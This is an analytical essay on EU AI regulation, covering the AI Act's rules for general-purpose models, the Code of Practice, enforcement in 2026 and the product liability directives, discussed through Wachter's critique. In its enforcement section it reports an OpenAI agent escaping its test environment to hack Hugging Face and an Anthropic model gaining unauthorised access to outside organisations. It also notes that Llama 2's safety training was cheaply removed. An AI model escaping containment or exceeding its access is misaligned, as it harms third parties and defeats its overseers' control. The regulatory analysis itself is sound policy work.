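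Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new model only if the changes took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For the largest Llama 3.1, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. Yet in 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a Llama 2 chat model with 70 billion parameters, using one graphics chip and less than $200. Someone who did the same to a newer model and passed it on would have no duties as a model provider. This is probably the best argument for Wachter's proposal to spell out responsibilities along the whole supply chain.

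### Disclosure in place of limits

Wachter thinks telling people about a harm is different from taking responsibility for it. She compares the rules to the way authorities might handle lead in a village well. They tell each household how much lead is in the water, and households can fit a filter if they think they need one. She would instead set a legal limit and clean the water at the well.

The comparison fits the lower tier well. A provider must record how its model performed, but no minimum score is required, so a start-up that builds on the model must decide for itself whether it is good enough. The villagers are better informed than most users of AI, who never see the technical documentation. The comparison is less fair to the upper tier, because Article 55 requires providers to reduce systemic risks, although it doesn't specify by how much.

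Lead is also easier for lawmakers to regulate because laboratories can measure it and doctors know how it affects children, whereas researchers disagree on how to measure bias or misinformation in a model. Wachter wants harmonised standards to set the limits, but that just leaves another committee with the same problem. Limits are easier to write when the output is plainly unacceptable. The 2026 ban on systems that lack reasonable safeguards against sexual deepfakes is the kind of rule she has in mind, one that applies at the source.

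Wachter makes the same complaint about products such as ChatGPT that are built on models. Unless a product's use is high-risk or banned, the Act requires little of the companies that provide or use it beyond the disclosure duties for chatbots and deepfakes.

Providers must also document a model's known or estimated energy consumption, but they need not reduce it or publish the figure. Meta chose to publish enough data to estimate the energy used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. Training took about 31 million hours of chip time, at a rated 700 watts per chip, or roughly 22 gigawatt-hours before cooling. The Act gives regulators no basis for judging that excessive. Wachter proposes using harmonised standards to set rules for measuring and cutting consumption. Article 40 already calls for standards on energy-efficient development, but companies need not follow them, and the Commission's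 first report on whether to propose binding measures is not due until August 2028.

Wachter's claim that the energy needed for AI rose 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018 is doubtful. The number most likely originates in an OpenAI analysis of the computation used in the largest training runs. Energy use rose much less because chips became more efficient.

### Evaluations and the Code of Practice

Wachter objects that providers in the upper tier need not publish their risk evaluations or submit them to anyone, so authorities learn of a problem only after harm has occurred. This was a fair description of the default in 2024, although, as she notes, the AI Office could always request the documentation. The situation has since changed for companies that sign the Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025 as a way for providers to show that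 they comply.

A company that signs the safety chapter of the code of practice sends the AI Office its framework for managing systemic risk. For each new model, it also sends a report on the risks it examined, the tests it ran and the safeguards it adopted, normally by the time of release. It must make an initial report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model. It must also generally bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company cannot find anyone qualified.

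OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance another way. The public sees little of what signatories send to regulators, since they publish only summaries, and only when these help with systemic risk. Wachter's point about secrecy still holds, but her point about regulators is out of date for most leading developers.

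Wachter proposes going further, with external audits like those under the Digital Services Act. That law requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year and lets approved researchers obtain data to study systemic risks. An annual audit would test whether a company's safeguards work, which the company's own report cannot do. She recognises that auditors may become too close to the companies. The supply of auditors is also a problem, since the European Commission accepts that external model evaluation is still developing and that methods may be inconsistent. She wants all general-purpose models audited, but it would make more sense to start with the upper tier, where there are fewer models and the companies can afford it.

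### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models on the market before August 2025, including Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply.

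The Digital Omnibus on AI also extended the AI Office's supervision from models to many of the products built on them. The office now supervises a product if the same company makes both the product and its model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, except in areas such as law enforcement and finance, which stay with national authorities. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The change adds none of the duties that Wachter wants for these products.

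The Commission first used its new powers to ask leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The questions followed two incidents in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). One question was whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

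In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Officially, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, has called the existing rules adequate for rogue agents (The News International, 2026, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*), but *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

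The case may depend on Article 2(8), which Wachter's chapter on these models does not discuss. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that the Act therefore does not cover either incident. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The guidelines partly support that view, because they treat a model's life as starting with its main training run and expect providers to assess risks throughout. The argument for coverage is much stronger if the agents ran on a model already on sale, or a later version of one, than if the model was purely experimental.

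The exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act's definition of that phrase describes a planned trial outside the laboratory, which an escape hardly fits. If the lawyers are right, the Act does not apply to a new model at the stage when its developer knows least about what it can do.

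## Compensation for harm caused by AI

Fines under the AI Act go to public authorities, so people harmed by an AI system need a civil claim to get compensation. In September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives to make such claims easier, but only one became law. Wachter wrote while both were still under negotiation, and argued that neither would help most victims.

Two claimants show where Wachter is right. One is a diabetic patient whose AI-controlled insulin pump gives her an overdose. The other is a job applicant whom a biased version of the ranking tool places near the bottom.

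| | Product Liability Directive (adopted) | AI Liability Directive (abandoned) |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the claimant can sue | Manufacturers, including software developers; importers and some others in the supply chain | Anyone at fault, including hospitals and employers that use AI |
| What she must prove | A defect, damage, and a causal link between them | Fault, damage, and that the system's output caused the damage |
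| What evidence a court can order | Relevant evidence on any product, once she has sued | Relevant evidence on high-risk systems only, even before she sues |
| What a court may presume | The defect, the causal link, or both | A breach of duty, if the defendant withholds evidence; the link between fault and output |
| Which losses count | Injury, property damage, loss of private data, and their consequences | Whatever national law compensates |

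### The injured patient

Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, a patient harmed by a pump can sue its manufacturer without proving carelessness. She must show that the pump was defective, meaning it lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect or the law requires. The court considers the pump's instructions, its foreseeable use and whether it can keep learning after sale. The manufacturer of a pump designed to learn remains liable if the pump learns to behave dangerously.

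Defects are harder to identify in software that is good but imperfect. Suppose the pump causes two dangerous overdoses a year for every 10,000 patients, while patients who work out their own doses suffer twenty. In *The European AI Liability Directives*, a critique of both proposals, law professor Hacker (2023) argues that courts should judge such a system as a whole rather than ask whether a human would have made the same mistake. Under his test, the pump would still be defective if a reasonable alternative design could have prevented the two overdoses and cost less than the harm expected from them.

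Wachter denies that the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) imposes strict liability, because the claimant must prove a defect and a causal link. But strict liability means liability without fault, and normally still requires causation. The directive's recitals, which explain the law but do not bind by themselves, repeatedly use the term "no-fault liability".

Her complaint still has some substance. When a court asks whether the manufacturer could reasonably have chosen a safer design, it comes close to asking whether the manufacturer took enough care. The manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence in some cases. Hacker, too, calls the regime "supposedly strict".

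Wachter calls the standard of proof "almost insurmountable", partly because a manufacturer may disclose technical documents that a layperson cannot use. The adopted directive partly addresses this objection. Once the patient has sued and shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. Under Article 9(6), it can also require the manufacturer to present that evidence in an easily understandable way, if the cost and effort are proportionate.

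A court must presume that an insulin pump is defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose the relevant evidence, the pump did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of injury the patient suffered, or the pump obviously malfunctioned. Releasing a day's insulin within minutes would probably qualify as an obvious malfunction. If the pump is defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the injury. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

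Wachter leaves out the presumption that matters most for AI, which is in Article 10(4). It applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The patient then needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the manufacturer has to disprove it. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity and state that a claimant need not explain how the AI system works or prove that her difficulties are excessive.

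Suppose an expert puts the chance that the dosing software caused the overdose at 65 percent, and that the patient mistyped her meal at 35 percent. National courts often demand a high degree of probability, so she might lose on that evidence. Under Article 10(4) of the directive, the same evidence should be enough to shift the burden of proof, although the directive does not define "likely". She still has to pay the expert, so Wachter is right about the cost of suing, but "almost insurmountable" is too strong for a physical injury.

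If the patient wins, she can recover her medical costs and lost income, and compensation for pain and suffering if national law allows it. She can also claim for medically recognised psychological harm. The adopted text covers lost data only if the owner does not use it for work. Wachter overstates this cover because she thinks it excludes only data used exclusively for professional purposes.

### The rejected applicant

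The job applicant almost certainly has no claim under the Product Liability Directive. Under Recital 24, purely financial loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. Her lost salary is a purely financial loss, so easier proof would not help her recover it. If the rejection caused a medically recognised depression, she could try to claim for that, but she would have to persuade a court that the hiring tool was unsafe.

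Wachter's criticism of the exclusion of purely financial losses holds in full, and an example of Hacker's shows how much the exclusion leaves out. A bank uses face recognition software trained on images of which only a quarter show women. The software mistakes a customer for a robber, and the bank freezes her account. She misses payments and loses her home. Her eviction costs and late fees are purely financial, so under the adopted directive she could not recover them from the developer. If a faulty update had wiped her family photographs, she could have claimed the cost of restoring them.

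The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) would have made it easier to prove claims that national law already recognised. Its Article 2(9) defines "duty of care", the standard of conduct that a defendant must have breached, but Wachter reads it as a list of the harms the directive covered. The proposal left each member state to decide which losses count.

To sue the provider of the ranking tool, the applicant would have had to show that the provider broke the AI Act's rules, such as those on training data or human oversight. To sue the employer, she could have shown that it ignored the tool's instructions. Because the tool is high-risk, a court could have ordered either company to disclose evidence before she sued, if her claim was plausible and the company had refused her request for it. If a defendant disobeyed an order to disclose evidence during the case, the court would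 have presumed a breach.

The next presumption concerned causation. Suppose the provider had trained the tool on too few women's CVs. If this was reasonably likely to have affected the ranking, the court would have presumed that it did, and the applicant would not have had to trace her own low score to the missing data. She would still have had to prove that she missed out on the job because of the low score, which is difficult when hundreds of people have applied.

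Wachter writes that the proposal covered only fully automated systems, so that an employer could avoid it by adding a token human. But Recital 15 excluded only cases in which a person made an assessment and the AI system did no more than supply information or advice. A recruiter who merely clicks to approve a hiring tool's list has hardly made an assessment. If 400 people apply and the recruiter reads only the tool's top twenty, nobody has assessed the applicant in 300th place, so the proposal would probably have covered her, but not the applicant in fifteenth place, whose CV the recruiter read and rejected.

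The Commission justified the exclusion by arguing that a claimant can trace the damage to a human decision as easily as if no AI had been involved. Hacker disagrees, because it can be just as hard to prove that proper oversight would have prevented the damage. He also found a gap in the presumption of causation, which linked the defendant's fault to the system's output. Oversight happens after the output, so an employer that failed to check the ranking could argue that the ranking would have been the same anyway. An updated 2024 draft from the Council of the EU kept the exclusion.

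Wachter also doubts that the proposal's protection of fundamental rights would have helped much against private companies. But discrimination law binds private employers too, as noted in connection with the Act's impact assessments, and the European Commission intended the proposal's presumptions to help with claims under such laws.

Existing law is more generous than the proposal in one respect, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the 1990 Dekker case that an employer's liability for sex discrimination cannot depend on fault. The applicant's difficulty is finding the facts she needs to shift the burden of proof to the employer. In the 2012 Meister case, as Hacker explains, the court held that rejected applicants have no right to see the employer's information, although a refusal to provide any can count against the employer. The abandoned directive would therefore have helped her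 most through disclosure, including from the tool's provider.

Data protection law offers another route to compensation, which Wachter's chapter on liability barely discusses. It covers immaterial harm from unlawful use of personal data, and the company must prove that it was not responsible. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily, and the same reasoning could apply to a ranking of job applicants. But the awards may be very small. Germany's highest civil court suggested in 2024 that about €100 could be appropriate for losing control of personal data in a leak from Facebook.

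### Makers of general-purpose models

The Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and providers of AI systems as manufacturers. A general-purpose model inside an insulin pump is a component. If a defect in the model makes the pump defective, the patient can sue the makers of both. A company such as OpenAI could therefore be liable, unless it proves that the defect came from the pump's design or from instructions the pump's manufacturer gave it.

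Free and open-source software is exempt from the Product Liability Directive if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer that builds such software into a product, such as a pump, is liable for any defect in the software. Meta's Llama models probably do not qualify for the exemption, because Meta is a business and its licence restricts some uses, whereas the directive's recitals describe licences that let anyone run, modify and redistribute the software. A person who removes a model's safety training has few duties under the AI Act, but can count as a manufacturer under the directive if the change is substantial and they supply the result commercially.

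The directive does not settle who pays when a patient takes the wrong dose on a chatbot's advice. According to its recitals, information is not a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not defective merely because it printed harmful health advice about horseradish. A chatbot's provider would rely on that ruling, while the patient would argue that the chatbot is software and that producing safe answers is part of its function.

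### Case numbers and awards

Wachter takes her litigation figures from the Commission's 2022 impact assessment. She reports between 209 and 452 product liability cases a year in the EU, or roughly one for every one to two million people. Compensation ranged from €20,000 to €1.5 million for a death, €1,500 to €700,000 for an injury, and €5,000 to €25,000 for property damage.

These figures concern the old 1985 directive. They are weak evidence of how many victims went without compensation, because insurers settle many claims out of court and public health systems pay for much of the treatment. They do support Wachter's point about small claims, since an expert report on dosing software could easily cost more than a €1,500 award.

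Wachter misdescribes the financial limits in the old product liability directive. The directive excluded property damage below €500, a minimum threshold that she calls a cap. It also let member states cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect. That cap had to be at least €70 million, but she gives €70 million as the highest cap allowed. The new directive has neither limit.

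Collective actions make small claims more practical. The new directive allows someone to bring a claim on behalf of injured people, and a separate EU law lets consumer organisations seek compensation and injunctions for many consumers at once. This could help thousands of patients with the same pump, though a job applicant may not count as a consumer. Wachter also objects that people cannot complain about harm they never notice, such as a job advertisement that an algorithm did not show them. An organisation that tests such systems is more likely to find this harm.

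### Wachter's remedies

Wachter proposes no-fault liability, a full reversal of the burden of proof and compensation for immaterial harm, without distinguishing between kinds of AI system. Hacker would reserve truly strict liability for high-risk systems that should not harm anyone when they work properly, such as medical AI and self-driving cars. For systems that rank and reject people, he would have courts presume a defect and causation but let the defendant rebut both.

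The distinction between discrimination and purely financial loss is sensible. If 400 people apply for one job, even a perfect ranking tool leaves 399 without it. If the provider had to pay for every loss its tool caused, all 399 would be entitled to compensation, so the law first has to define which rejections are wrongful. Discrimination law already does this, so lawmakers could extend the directive to discrimination fairly easily. Covering every purely financial loss would be much harder.

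Industry opposed the other two changes. In the 233 responses to the European Commission's consultation, most businesses called strict liability disproportionate, and businesses warned against fully reversing the burden of proof. The Commission agreed that a reversal might hamper innovation. But it also cited a survey in which 43 percent of companies that planned to adopt AI named liability as an external obstacle, so unclear rules can also discourage businesses from adopting AI. A full reversal would add little for the patient, who can already rely on Article 10(4), but would help the applicant more because the employer and the provider hold nearly all the evidence.

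Wachter also wants temporary bans, compulsory audits and orders to redesign or recall harmful systems, because companies may treat damages as a cost of doing business. Authorities can already order corrections and recalls under the AI Act and product safety law. Victims cannot force them to do so, because a complaint under Article 85 of the AI Act does not oblige the authority to act. A stronger right to complain would achieve more of what she wants than a change to the liability rules, which deal with one claimant's loss at a time.

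### The withdrawal and the December deadline

The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the AI Liability Directive, because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". It took the decision on 16 July and published the withdrawal on 6 October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). Commissioner Henna Virkkunen argued that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across the EU, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025).

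Hacker had warned of fragmentation too, because the proposal set only minimum rules and member states could go further. He proposed a single regulation for all AI liability. Withdrawal instead leaves the applicant with 27 sets of national fault rules, the problem the Commission had proposed the directive to reduce. The Commission said it would assess its future approach, according to Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* (2025), but did not commit to a new proposal.

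Axel Voss, who led Parliament's work on the proposal, accused the Commission of choosing "a Wild West approach that only benefits Big Tech", as the law firm Wiggin reported. The technology industry had pushed for simpler rules, and the US vice president, JD Vance, criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris on the day of the announcement. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) suggests that American opposition may have influenced the decision, but adds that the proposal was already in trouble.

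The evidence of opposition within the EU institutions is stronger. Parliament's internal market committee had called the directive premature and unnecessary and wanted the lead committee to reject it, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page. Poland, which held the Council presidency at the time, wanted to continue work on it. Lobbying may have contributed to the withdrawal, but the withdrawal does not show that lobbying was decisive.

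Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new Product Liability Directive into national law. The new rules cover products that first go on sale after 8 December. The original text said after 9 December, and the old directive covered only products sold before 9 December, so neither directive covered products first sold on that date until the European Union corrected the error in May 2026. An insulin pump already on the market stays under the old rules, although a substantial software update may bring it under the new ones.

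If a member state misses the deadline, the patient generally cannot rely on the directive directly against a private manufacturer. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and she may be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay. Either route would be slower and less certain than the presumption in Article 10(4).
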